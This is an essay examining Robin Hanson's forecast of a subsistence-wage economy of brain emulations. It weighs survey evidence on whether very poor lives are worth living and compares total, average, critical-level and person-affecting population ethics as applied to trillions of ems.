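Poor humans usually suffer hardships such as hunger and untreated illness, and have little time to themselves. Hanson's ems would also have low incomes and little free time, but would mostly escape such hardships. An em who worked twelve hours and slept eight would have four hours to herself on a working day.

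She would spend them in luxurious virtual surroundings. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* replied that people can get only so much pleasure from their surroundings, and another that ems who ignored theirs would outcompete ems who enjoyed them. Both may be right about beaches and palaces, but the absence of hunger and disease matters much more and costs an em's employer nothing.

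Ems might also find shortages easier to bear, because humans evolved to suffer when they lack food but not when they lack computing time. But an em without savings would still fear losing her job, even if she lived in a pleasant virtual house.

### The argument from history

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson tells readers who find near-subsistence wages scary that almost all animals have lived on the equivalent, that almost all humans did until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan thinks a middle-class American whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would feel "even worse" on hearing this. Hanson replied that he was giving readers something to bear in mind, not telling them to stop worrying. Caplan found this evasive, because Hanson often presents the em world favourably and then, when challenged, says he is only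 forecasting.

Caplan is right that sharing a fate with others is no comfort. But the parent is upset because she expected her child to have a much better life. Hanson needs to resist the conclusion that the child would be better off never having been born, and the parent probably wouldn't draw that conclusion.

Hanson made the argument more fully to Stuart Armstrong. He said Armstrong seemed to think that the typical animal and human in history had lives not worth living, and would prefer that they had never existed. Armstrong would then have to see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might doubt whether his own existence justified all the suffering that led to it. Hanson guessed that Armstrong most wanted people very much like himself to stay in charge.

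Armstrong replied, "I'd prefer that their lives were better, rather than there were more of them." He also rejected the guess about his motives, saying that to avoid the Malthusian future he would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics, white people or anyone else who shared his characteristics. He wanted a great deal of change, toward more freedom and more fun.

Another reader complained that Hanson had offered a false dichotomy, and this seems right. Someone can believe medieval peasants had lives worth living and still prefer a future with fewer people who live better, so Armstrong's preference doesn't require him to regret history.

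Armstrong's own defence was that his moral theory only has to be consistent about the future, because nobody can change the past. That excuses him from saying whether his ancestors should have existed, but it doesn't settle what their lives were like for them. If a life of long hours and low income was worth living in 1300, a similar life would presumably be worth living on a computer.

When a participant pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. "That sounds good to me," he said. Armstrong could agree that each of those lives was worth living and still deny that adding them was an improvement. Their disagreement would then be about how to add up welfare across a population.

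Bostrom is less willing to reason from history. In a passage of chapter 11 quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he imagines what might become of biological humans if their numbers grew without limit. Most could be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and pleasure drugs that they couldn't afford. He says their lives need not resemble anything humans have known as hunter-gatherers, farmers or office workers. *Superintelligence 18* considers this outcome fairly unlikely, since humans who kept some capital and didn't multiply too fast would do well. But Bostrom's point also applies to ems. If life at subsistence could be so unlike earlier poverty, our ancestors' ability to cope with theirs is little evidence that ems would cope too.

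We don't know much about how our ancestors felt, either. *From the Paleolithic to the Present*, a history of happiness, points out that nobody can survey the dead. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Holden Karnofsky reviewed the evidence on life before farming and marked self-assessed well-being, friendship, freedom, job satisfaction and meaning as "unknown". Hanson's claim that most creatures at subsistence have valued their lives therefore rests mainly on their behavior, such as looking for food, running from danger and raising young.

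### Does wanting to live make a life worth living?

An antelope runs from a lion whether or not it has enjoyed its life. Antelopes that didn't run left fewer descendants, so natural selection would produce this behaviour even in a species whose members were mostly miserable.

Selection for wanting to live could be far stronger among ems, because an em who would rather not exist won't agree to be copied. Wanting to go on living would then be weaker evidence that an em's life is worth living. Suppose that 99 per cent of people whose lives are worth living want to go on, and so do 70 per cent of people whose lives aren't. If we start at 50 per cent that someone's life is worth living, learning that she wants to go on raises the probability to 59 per cent. If many rounds of copying raised the 70 per cent figure to 95 among ems, learning the same thing about an em would raise the probability from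 50 per cent to only 51.

Even without selection, people have reasons to stay alive that have little to do with whether their lives are good for them. One reader of the exchange between Hanson and Armstrong, a middle-aged translator, had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and didn't want to die, partly because dying is probably very nasty. But if somebody had proposed creating a second person to live the same life up to that point, the translator would have asked, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" Another reader knew several people who thought their lives weren't worth living but kept going because they wanted to make the world better. The philosopher William MacAskill cites a survey in which 9 per cent of Americans wished they had never been born.

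Ems would have similar reasons. A conscientious em might keep working because her husband or clan depended on her, and clans would have a strong incentive to encourage this. So although Hanson gives great weight to what ems would say about their lives, their testimony would count for much less than the same testimony from people who had not been selected for giving it.

### Better tests for an em

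Copying seems a better test than survival. An em who declines to make a copy doesn't face death or abandon anyone, so her decision is closer to the translator's question about creating a second person. In another online discussion of Hanson's scenario, one participant suggested looking at whether ems wanted more copies of themselves and faster speeds. He added that if owners were copying ems without asking, that would be evidence against their lives being good. A second participant wondered what else could count against the view that em lives are good, since ems who want copies will multiply however miserable they are.

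Counting originals instead of copies partly solves that problem. Suppose a million people try life as an em and only one of them, Cora, chooses to make copies. Before long nearly every em is a copy of Cora, and almost all ems polled support copying. The share of originals who chose to make copies, one in a million, is more informative. If 900,000 of the original million had chosen to make copies after a few years of the work, that would be strong evidence that the life was good. Even then, somebody would have to check that they expected the copies to be glad to exist, and weren't simply hoping to profit from the copies' labour.

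The speed at which an em chooses to run is weak evidence of whether her life is worth living. A retired em who runs twice as fast spends her savings about twice as quickly, so she gets about the same total amount of experience. Her choice only shows when she wants to have that experience. Working ems also have other reasons to run fast, such as keeping up with colleagues and avoiding the low status of slow ems.

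A more revealing test would be whether an em with some money spent it on extra waking hours. Her clan could instead store her cheaply and restart her when there was something she looked forward to. Since she wouldn't be dying, fear of death would affect the choice less. If she preferred storage to another ordinary day, that would be some evidence that she didn't find her ordinary days worth living.

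The best evidence would come from ems who hadn't been selected, over thousands of rounds of copying, for their willingness to live this way. Researchers could scan volunteers from many walks of life, give them a typical em's hours and income for a year, and ask whether they would choose the year again. Volunteers for a brain scan aren't a random sample, though, and a year might be too short for boredom to set in.

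### How very poor people rate their lives

There are no ems to ask, so the closest evidence comes from people with very low incomes. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 1,820 poor people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. Their consumption averaged $329 per person a year, or about 90 cents a day. The interviewers first taught them about small probabilities with pictures and practice questions, then asked what they would pay, in instalments over ten years, to reduce their own or their children's risk of dying. The answers implied that they valued preventing one death at between $66,795 and $90,453, after adjusting for local prices. The paper concludes that very poor people may value survival more highly than estimates extrapolated from rich countries suggest.

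The researchers also asked respondents to choose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave people cash. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that in a 2025 follow-up, roughly a quarter of respondents in Kenya said no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. Some may have answered from firm moral conviction, and others may have refused to consider the trade.

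These results make it hard to claim that people on a dollar a day regard their lives as worthless. But paying to avoid death is another way of expressing a wish to live, so it has the same weaknesses as evidence. For example, a mother may pay a great deal to stay alive because her children need her.

Ratings of life as a whole don't depend on fear of death in the same way, and they are less favourable. The poor respondents in Ghana and Kenya rated their lives 2.8 on average, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Pew Research Center found that 30 per cent of all Tanzanians, 29 per cent of Ugandans and 25 per cent of Ghanaians and Kenyans rated their lives at 3 or below. In Afghanistan, two-thirds of people gave a score of 0 or 1, according to RNA News' *Afghans report the lowest life satisfaction in the world*. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?*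 (2017) compares average incomes with Gallup surveys of satisfaction with living standards. It finds that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied, and concludes that there is no evidence for a romantic view of poverty.

A low place on the ladder doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels bad from day to day. When the respondents in Ghana and Kenya described the steps, they talked most often about money and possessions, and much less about health. Someone at 2.8 may only be reporting that she is poor, and some people with little money are quite satisfied. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cites a study of the Himba, herders in Namibia, which found that those living a traditional, seminomadic life were more satisfied than a matched sample of people in the United Kingdom.

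The ratings could mislead us about ems in either direction. Ems would be spared much of what makes human poverty miserable, such as hunger and sick children, so an em could be happier than a human with an equally low income. But she could also enjoy most of her days and still rate her life poorly because she compared it with the lives of the rich humans who own her hardware.

### Where is the zero point?

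Whether a life at 2.8 is worth living depends on where on the ladder a life stops being better than nothing, which researchers call the neutral point. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects the surveys used to estimate it.

| What the researchers asked about | Respondents | Neutral point (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
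| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against its quality | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Choosing between policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Choosing between policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
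| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, almost exactly where the poor respondents in Ghana and Kenya placed themselves. But the estimates are so far apart that the average settles very little. Economists who use these scales often value extra years of life by subtracting the neutral point from a person's rating and adding up the result over those years. For thirty years at 2.8, that gives:

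30 × (2.8 − 0.56) = 67.2

30 × (2.8 − 2.82) = −0.6

30 × (2.8 − 5.30) = −75

So the same thirty years come out as clearly good, about neutral or very bad, depending on which survey we use.

The lowest figure deserves little weight, even though it comes from people in the same two countries. According to MacAskill's notes on that survey, about half of the 70 respondents gave answers implying that no step on the ladder was worse than being dead. The answers of a significant minority implied that life on the bottom step was infinitely bad. Some of the ten people interviewed separately had evidently misunderstood the question.

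Part of the disagreement is about what makes a life good, and more surveys can't resolve that part. As Dupret and Plant explain, someone who thinks only happiness matters will put the neutral point where good and bad feelings balance, at 5 on a happiness scale. Someone who thinks a good life is one its owner is satisfied with can let each person decide where the neutral point lies. These views may differ less than they seem to, because people might choose 2 out of 10 for satisfaction if they think someone with that score would be unhappy about as often as happy.

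Both ends of the range are hard to accept. If the neutral point on the satisfaction scale is 5, it would be bad to extend the lives of many people now living, most of whom would strongly disagree. If it is 0, even a life of constant agony can't be bad. Most of the survey answers that mention death or being alive fall between 0.5 and 2.5. By that standard, the average poor Ghanaian or Kenyan has a life somewhat better than nothing, but a great many Afghans do not. All the estimates in the table are above 0, and all but the lowest are above 1.

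### Would an em skip her working day?

Another method avoids scales. The blog post *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) relays MacAskill's description of an unpublished study in which psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times of day. They asked people whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if this had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would go straight to drinking it. People chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking hours.

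They might have been impatient for whatever came next, even if they were enjoying themselves. In his notes, MacAskill gives two reasons to doubt this. In a smaller study, people skipped a similar amount when they looked back on a day that was already over. Happier people also skipped less, which wouldn't happen if everyone were just comparing each activity with the next one.

For ems, much depends on which hours people skip. If people mostly skip work, an em who works twelve hours a day might want to skip three-quarters of her waking life. The method doesn't measure how bad the skipped hours are, so her life could still be worth living if the work were only mildly unpleasant and the other four hours were good enough. But the margin would be much narrower than it is for most people in rich countries.

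The result is more worrying for spurs, who spend their whole separate existence at work. If Cora would happily skip two hours of checking contracts, each of her spurs lives only through hours she would skip. Cora's satisfaction with her life as a whole, which includes her evenings, would be very weak evidence of whether those hours were worth having. Someone who regards a spur as part of Cora's life can weigh those hours against her leisure, but she has very little leisure compared with so much work.

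### How much life would people give up to avoid poverty?

*For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2026), the largest study of poverty and lifespan, asked people to weigh one against the other. It surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had caught a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but its cost would leave them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives.

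Suppose a person has *D* years left without the drug and would gain *N* years by taking it. Let θ be the share of a year's value that she would lose by being poor, so that a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ of an ordinary year. If she cares equally about early and late years, she should take the drug when

(*D* + *N*)(1 − θ) > *D*, which means θ < *N* ÷ (*D* + *N*).

Someone who would accept 20 years in poverty instead of 10 ordinary years therefore has a θ below 0.5. The researchers varied the offers to estimate how θ was distributed across the population. The mean and the median both fell between 0.5 and 1. The researchers prefer a figure of 0.75, which would make a year in poverty worth a quarter of an ordinary year.

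The results were similar across countries, ages and social groups. They also changed little when the researchers showed people pictures of what poverty would look like, or asked what the average person would choose. The respondents were internet users, who in the poorer countries are better educated than the general population, but adjusting for education made almost no difference.

Decerf and colleagues assumed from the start that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead, because governments can't treat the death of a poor person as an improvement. Their estimate that such a year is worth a quarter of an ordinary one therefore can't prove Hanson's view that it is worth living. The individual choices are better evidence. Anyone who took the drug preferred a longer life in poverty to a shorter life out of poverty, which makes sense only if they expected the poor years to be worth something.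 People who refused even 40 extra years may have thought that life in poverty was worth very little, or that it was worse than nothing.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that ending hunger and cold would remove most of what people dislike about poverty. The poverty line was about $950 a year per person in Nigeria but $16,800 in the United States, where few people just below it are starving. If material hardship were the main problem, Americans should have minded poverty far less than Nigerians did, yet the estimates were of the same order. Americans may have been imagining something worse than life on $16,000. They may also have been thinking about losing status, security, or things they were used to, and ems could suffer from all of these losses. The first ems would remember being successful humans and know what they had lost, though later ems who had known nothing else for centuries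 might not miss it.

Nobody has surveyed people on whether they would accept extra years of healthy, comfortable life if they had to work the hours that Hanson's ems do. Many probably would, since many respondents in these surveys chose extra years in ordinary poverty. But their answers would depend on what they imagined the work to be like, whereas an em would experience it for three-quarters of her waking hours.

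## Do trillions of poor but worthwhile lives make a future good?

Even if a typical em's life is slightly better for her than no life at all, it doesn't follow that a world with trillions of ems is better than a world without them. To get from one claim to the other, we need an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, as Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Population ethics is the part of axiology that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

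A life has welfare 0 if it is exactly as good as no life at all for whoever lives it. Suppose there are 8 billion humans at welfare 50, and an em economy adds 10 trillion ems at welfare 1 without making any human better or worse off.

On the total view, we add up everyone's welfare. The humans contribute 8 billion × 50 = 0.4 trillion and the ems contribute 10 trillion, so the world improves from 0.4 to 10.4 trillion. On the average view, we divide that sum by the number of people. The average falls from 50 to about 1, so the world gets much worse. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. If that level is 2, each human adds 48 and each em subtracts 1, so the ems turn a good world into a very bad one.

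| View | Humans only | With ems at welfare 1 | With ems at welfare −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.4 trillion | 10.4 trillion | −9.6 trillion |
| Average | 50 | about 1 | about −1 |
| Critical level of 2 | 0.4 trillion | −9.6 trillion | −29.6 trillion |

People who take a person-affecting view judge a change by whom it benefits or harms, rather than by scoring the world as a whole. The philosopher David Heyd, who defends such a view, holds that value depends on the needs, interests and ideals of actual human beings and that we can't ascribe it "to the world". On a strict version, only people who already exist, or will exist whatever we decide, give us reasons to act. Adding the ems would then be neither good nor bad in itself. If em labour made human shareholders richer, that would be a reason to create ems, even if every em had welfare −1.

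Few people would accept that last result, so many defenders of person-affecting views add an asymmetry. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes views on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating bad lives but no reason to create good ones. It also describes a variant that requires the future's good to outweigh its bad. In the example, the humans' 0.4 trillion could offset em lives at −0.04 each, but not worse ones.

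### What the total hides

Nobody knows whether em welfare would be above zero, and on the total view a small chance of serious misery can outweigh a large chance of modest contentment. If ems had an 80 per cent chance of a welfare level of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of −5, their expected contribution to total welfare would be −2 trillion.

A total also doesn't show how welfare varies among ems. If 9 trillion of them were at 2 and the other trillion at −8, the total would still be 10 trillion, so on the total view this world is exactly as good as one in which every em is at 1. Such inequality is realistic, because the lawyers and engineers might enjoy their work while ems in routine jobs suffered. Someone who thinks we have especially strong reasons not to create miserable people will find the unequal world far worse.

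### How repugnant is the repugnant conclusion?

Parfit set out the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It would apply to a world of 10 trillion ems at welfare 1 and no humans, which on the total view would be 25 times as good as a world of 8 billion humans at welfare 50. Parfit found the conclusion hard to accept, as do most people who have thought about it.

But the example differs from Parfit's case because the humans are still there, and the ems take nothing from them. Adding the ems is much harder to object to, and the theories on which it is bad have awkward implications. On the average view, adding 10 trillion ems at welfare 49 would also be bad, even though their lives would be almost as good as ours. The same view implies that if everyone alive were in agony at −50, adding trillions more people at −49 would be an improvement.

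A critical level of 2 leads to a different difficulty. Adding 10 trillion ems at welfare 1 makes the world worse by 10 trillion, while adding 1 trillion ems at −5 makes it worse by only 7 trillion. So it would be better to create a trillion miserable ems than ten trillion who were glad to exist. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. A critical level also doesn't fully escape Parfit's problem, since 10 trillion ems at 2.1 would still outweigh 8 billion humans at 50.

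Parfit also showed that if we accept the added lives, it is hard to avoid preferring a huge population with low welfare to a small one with high welfare. Suppose human wealth would help ems so much that sharing it equally would put all humans and ems at welfare 2. Sharing would then double total and average welfare and end the inequality. If adding the ems didn't make the world worse, and sharing made it better, then 10 trillion people at 2 are better than 8 billion at 50. To reject that conclusion, one has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" works consistently across all three worlds.

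Parfit treated this as a puzzle about ranking imaginary populations, but in an em economy somebody would actually demand that humans share their resources with digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that a basic income allocated by benefit would go mostly to digital minds, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for a year. An equal payment to everyone would have to be too small for a human to live on. Once such minds exist, humans can no longer refuse to share on the grounds that we owe nothing to merely possible people. The paper concludes that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to hand over all our resources and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar sees the prospect of such claims as a reason not to create beings who could make them.

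So anyone who welcomes ems because humans would lose nothing assumes that humans could keep what they have and could justify this to trillions of much poorer people.

### Hanson's gratitude and Hughes's rights

In a 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes raised the repugnant conclusion. He asked whether Hanson's scenario, read as a recommendation, meant creating as many beings as possible even if each was less happy. Hanson agreed that the scenario was a concrete application of the problem, but he doesn't find the conclusion repugnant.

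Hanson defended creating ems by appealing to gratitude for his own existence. He thinks the people who created him did a good thing worthy of praise, and that by the same reasoning it would be good to create an em whose life is worth living. He therefore counts it against laws to raise em wages that they would prevent some of these lives, though he added that this needn't be decisive. When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson answered that the poorest in dollar terms would be the ems whom the policy might prevent from existing.

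These remarks put Hanson close to the total view, but he didn't say that the sum of welfare settles every question. He called them his "current leanings" and thought nobody should feel very confident about such matters.

Hughes replied that only existing people, whether ems or humans, have rights. He wanted the greatest possible happiness for everyone who will exist, but he saw no obligation to bring anyone into existence, so he thought limits on copying would make perfect sense.

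Hughes may be correct about rights, but that doesn't answer Hanson, who claimed only that creating good lives is good. Writing a symphony could be a good thing to do even though nobody has a right to have it written. To refute Hanson, Hughes would need to show that a new happy life doesn't improve the world, and he didn't argue for that.

Hanson's gratitude shows that his life is good for him, and perhaps that his parents acted well, but it doesn't show that they would have done anything wrong, or left the world worse, by having no children.

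Pummer argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that the happiness in a possible life gives us a reason that can permit us to create it, but never one that requires us to. Parents may therefore justify having a child by pointing to the good things in her life, even though some of it will be painful, while couples who remain childless violate no duty. Applied to ems, this would let someone make copies of Cora if their lives were good enough, without requiring anyone to do so. This leaves room for both Hanson's gratitude and Hughes's denial of a duty. But the view is about what we may or must do, so Hanson could accept it and still think that a world with more Coras is better.

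### Is a spur a person or a part of one?

Average and critical-level views also require us to decide how many people there are. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, because they diverge quickly. Hughes generally agreed, but thought the answer would depend on how far the copies were extensions of one mind. He could imagine a single consciousness spread over many networked bodies, and he wasn't sure whether a clan of copies was one very rich person or a huge number of very poor ones. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

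On the total view, the number of people we count makes little difference, as long as welfare adds up hour by hour. Suppose each hour that Cora or a spur spends on contracts is worth 0.001, and each hour of Cora's leisure is worth 0.01. Her clan's day has 2,000 hours of work and 14 of leisure, so it is worth 2.14 regardless of the count.

With a critical level of 2 for each life, it matters a great deal whether spurs are separate people. A spur who lives for two hours has a lifetime welfare of 0.002. If she is a separate person, she makes the world worse by 1.998, and 999 such spurs make it worse by nearly 2,000 every day. If the spurs are all part of Cora, there is only one life to assess, which may be well above the critical level. We could avoid this problem by setting a critical level for each hour of experience, but a level that seems modest for a whole human life was not meant to be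 applied to a few hours of work.

Frequent deletion could matter on the total view too. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that if death is bad in itself, not only because of the life it cuts short, then rapid turnover increases the harm per year of life. In the example, a loss of just 0.003 for each spur's death would cancel out the whole value of the clan's day.

### What does Bostrom commit himself to?

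Bostrom has written some of the best-known arguments about the value of enormous future populations, but that doesn't mean he holds the total view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculates how many potential lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. He estimates that the stars in our local supercluster could support about 10²³ biological humans, so we lose more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay, as many as all the ems in the example. If computers ran the minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

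But he presents the implications as advice to people who hold certain theories. Standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Person-affecting utilitarians should give more weight to speed, since people alive now can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. Bostrom doesn't say which group is right, though he argues that his conclusion about waste holds for many people who aren't utilitarians. They need only agree that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are happy and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and weaker versions of these conditions would also be enough.

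In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a person-affecting perspective and an impersonal one, on which "the more happy lives created, the better". He examines policy from both, and warns that the distinction barely hints at the moral complexities. He also leaves the question open in chapter 11, where he writes that if ems' lives lost music, friendship and play, the result might strike us as "abhorrent, worthless, or merely impoverished" depending on our theory of value. He can even sound as if he favors the average view, as when he calls it a sad thought that plagues and massacres may have done more for human welfare than anything else in history, because they raised the average survivor above subsistence. But this remark is no better evidence of which theory he holds than his calculations about lost lives are.

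His paper with Shulman is closer to a recommendation. They say that most people would reject a strict person-affecting ethic, because it implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They suggest that we might give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. Because we might have the wrong moral theory, they also favour setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think new digital minds could probably make better use of everything.

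They illustrate the idea with a split that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds who are extremely good at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian gets almost everything she wants. Humans also do very well if the economy has grown enough. In an economy a million times the present size, their share would be a hundred times everything we have now.

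Much more recently, in an online discussion of a paper he had written from a person-affecting standpoint, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that this standpoint was the correct one. He thought it might be one component of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and he described his earlier papers as mostly working out what follows from an impersonal perspective. He thinks that failing to create something better would be an enormous loss, and he wants arrangements that do well on several moral theories at once. Neither view settles whether he would prefer 10 trillion poor ems to none.

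Bostrom's writings differ on an important assumption, that future lives would be worth living. In 2003 he called this a weak assumption, partly because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide "at least the minimally favorable conditions" for such lives. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* gives a reason to doubt it. A competitive economy might be able to give its workers good lives but not do so, because miserable workers were slightly more profitable. If so, a larger population would make matters worse.

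### Better than what?

In the online exchange between Hanson and Stuart Armstrong, a participant asked whether we should work to avoid the em future or bring it about. Hanson said his answer depended on the alternative. He compared the em world with the same future without ems, while Armstrong compared it with a future of fewer people and better lives. They could therefore have agreed on an ethical theory and still reached opposite verdicts.

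The table below keeps the 8 billion humans at welfare 50 and sets the poor ems against several other populations.

| Ems in addition to the humans | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 trillion | 50 |
| 10 trillion at 1 | 10.4 trillion | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion at 8 | 8.4 trillion | 8.3 |
| 1 trillion at 12 | 12.4 trillion | 12.3 |
| 10 trillion at 20 | 200.4 trillion | 20.0 |

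On the total view, 10 trillion poor ems are much better than none, and slightly better than a trillion at welfare 8. They are worse than a trillion at welfare 12, and far worse than 10 trillion at welfare 20. Someone can therefore accept the repugnant conclusion and still object to an economy of poor ems if its resources could have supported better lives. The website essay *Population Ethics* describes the total view's main practical lesson as the importance of civilisation's long-term flourishing, and the future it describes is one of "highly fulfilling lives".

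Whether fewer, richer ems would add up to more welfare depends on how close subsistence is to the point where life stops being worth living. Suppose there is a fixed stock of resources *R*, that each em receives an income *c*, and that life is exactly neutral at an income of *c*₀. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, which would give

total welfare = (*R* ÷ *c*) × ln(*c* ÷ *c*₀).

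Here *R* ÷ *c* is the number of ems, and the logarithm is the welfare of each. The total is greatest when *c* is about 2.7 times *c*₀. At lower incomes there are more ems, but each has so little welfare that the extra numbers don't make up for it. If competition held incomes at 1.1 times *c*₀, then removing 60 per cent of the ems and sharing the resources among the rest would more than quadruple the total. (This assumes that nobody suffers in the removal, so it is better to think of the ems as never having existed.)

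The result changes if ems can't work well on so little. If the cheapest productive em needed rest, company and surroundings that cost three times *c*₀, then raising incomes further would reduce the total, and subsistence would be the best available outcome on the total view. So Hanson's case is much stronger if productive ems must live fairly well than if they can work on almost nothing.

The formula leaves out growth. Ems with more leisure would do less of the work of building new hardware, so later populations would be smaller for a while. A total utilitarian might accept poverty now for the sake of more lives later. But Bostrom's calculation about delay suggests that a utilitarian shouldn't sacrifice much for faster growth. If richer ems made civilisation even slightly more likely to survive, that would outweigh a great many years of slower growth.

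*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests a comparison that makes the em economy look even worse, with minds designed to be happier than humans can be. Human pleasures fade through boredom and habit, and evolution probably gave us pains more intense than our pleasures, because a moment in a fire can harm an animal more than any meal can help it. Engineers might be able to design minds without these limits. If the same computers could run such minds instead of poor ems, both the total and average views would favour the change. But competitive firms would make it only if the happier minds did the work as cheaply.

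A strict person-affecting view gives us no grounds to object when firms choose the poor ems. Cora's copy at welfare 1 can't complain that the firm should have made a happier mind, because that mind wouldn't have been her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Pummer answers that we can have a duty to create people who suffer less instead of different people who suffer more, even if we had no duty to create anyone. That would let Hughes condemn a firm for making miserable workers when it could have made contented ones, without conceding that the firm had to make any.

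In his exchange with Armstrong, Hanson answered comparisons with better worlds by saying that people overestimate how much they can influence such large events. In his view, we can't choose between ems, other kinds of AI and neither, though we might make an em world arrive a little sooner or more smoothly. If he is right, the imaginary trillion at welfare 12 are irrelevant, because nobody can bring them about.

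Bostrom thinks that a singleton could bring about better worlds, so he has more reason to count their absence as a loss. This part of the dispute is as much about what anyone has the power to achieve as about ethics. But Hanson's reply addresses only what we should do. If a better world is unattainable, holding out for it is pointless, but that doesn't make the em world any better.

### Hanson's marks out of ten

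In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson protested that his book claimed expertise on facts and not on values, but he answered in a comment at Econlib (2016):

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage | 5 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage, and biological humans die out within a year | 4.9 |

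Caplan's first question was about Earth as it is, but Hanson took him to be asking about the value of the entire future, so he rated a future in which AI never appears. He gave the em stage a higher score because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing further. The three extra points therefore don't measure how good he thinks em lives are. Someone who thought those lives were worth nothing could give the same scores if she expected something good to come after them.

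The gap of 0.1 is more revealing. Hanson thinks the death of every biological human would make the future only slightly worse, and still much better than one in which humans carried on alone. This fits the total view, since removing the humans in the example would reduce total welfare by only 4 per cent. On a person-affecting view, their deaths would be terrible, because eight billion existing people would lose their lives for the benefit of others who need never have existed.

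Hanson may also think that humanity would survive in the ems. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds whose psychology is much like ours. He expects many of us to value this very differently from human extinction as we usually picture it. The loss of human organisms would matter less to someone who wants good lives to continue than to someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is now, who may also care about physical likeness, though neither attitude would make up for the deaths to the people who died.

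In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers the narrower question of how to judge the em era for its own sake. He observes in the chapter *Choices* that many people care so little about anything beyond the near future that the em era is "a big zero to them". Others care mainly about the very distant future, and so about what ems might lead to, a subject he leaves outside the book. His favourable verdict in that chapter therefore answers a different question from his scores at Econlib, and we can't infer from those scores how much of the 5 he would give to the em era alone.

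He begins the chapter with the standards that people actually seem to use. In a 2013 study, Bain and colleagues asked people to evaluate possible futures for 2050. Participants cared most about whether future people would be honest, sincere, warm and friendly. They cared a little about self-discipline, equality, meaning in life and the environment, and hardly at all about population, pleasure, wealth, poverty, freedom and disease.

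The survey doesn't give much support to either side of the argument about numbers. If the respondents were right, it would matter little that there were ten trillion ems or that they were poor. But Hanson suspects that people think about the distant future abstractly, and that abstract thinking is partly for making a good impression. By praising kindness in people who don't exist yet, he thinks, we show our neighbours that we respect the usual norms. If he is right, the survey is weak evidence about what makes a future good.

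It may still tell us how people would react to the em world. Someone who read that ems were poor but kind might be more willing to call them worthy descendants than someone who read that they were rich and cruel. By that standard, how good the em economy was would depend on the kind of people that copying and competition produced.

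## Should values changed by competition be accepted or resisted?

Ems could be kind to one another and still want a world that most of us would reject. Hanson expects them to be more religious and conformist than we are, to have little leisure, and to end their spurs (copies made for short tasks) without distress. Changes like these over generations in what people want and approve of are usually called value drift. If ems were content with values we find repellent, we could take that as a reason to stop those values from spreading, or as a reason to distrust our own reaction.

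### Before disowning our descendants

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, Hanson says that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'. He expects this forecast to disturb many readers, some of whom may want to fight to continue the industrial era. He grants that rejecting the em future may keep them "true to their core values". But he advises them to first look closely at the em era as its typical residents see it, to learn what they enjoy and take pride in, and to "listen to their criticisms of your era and values."

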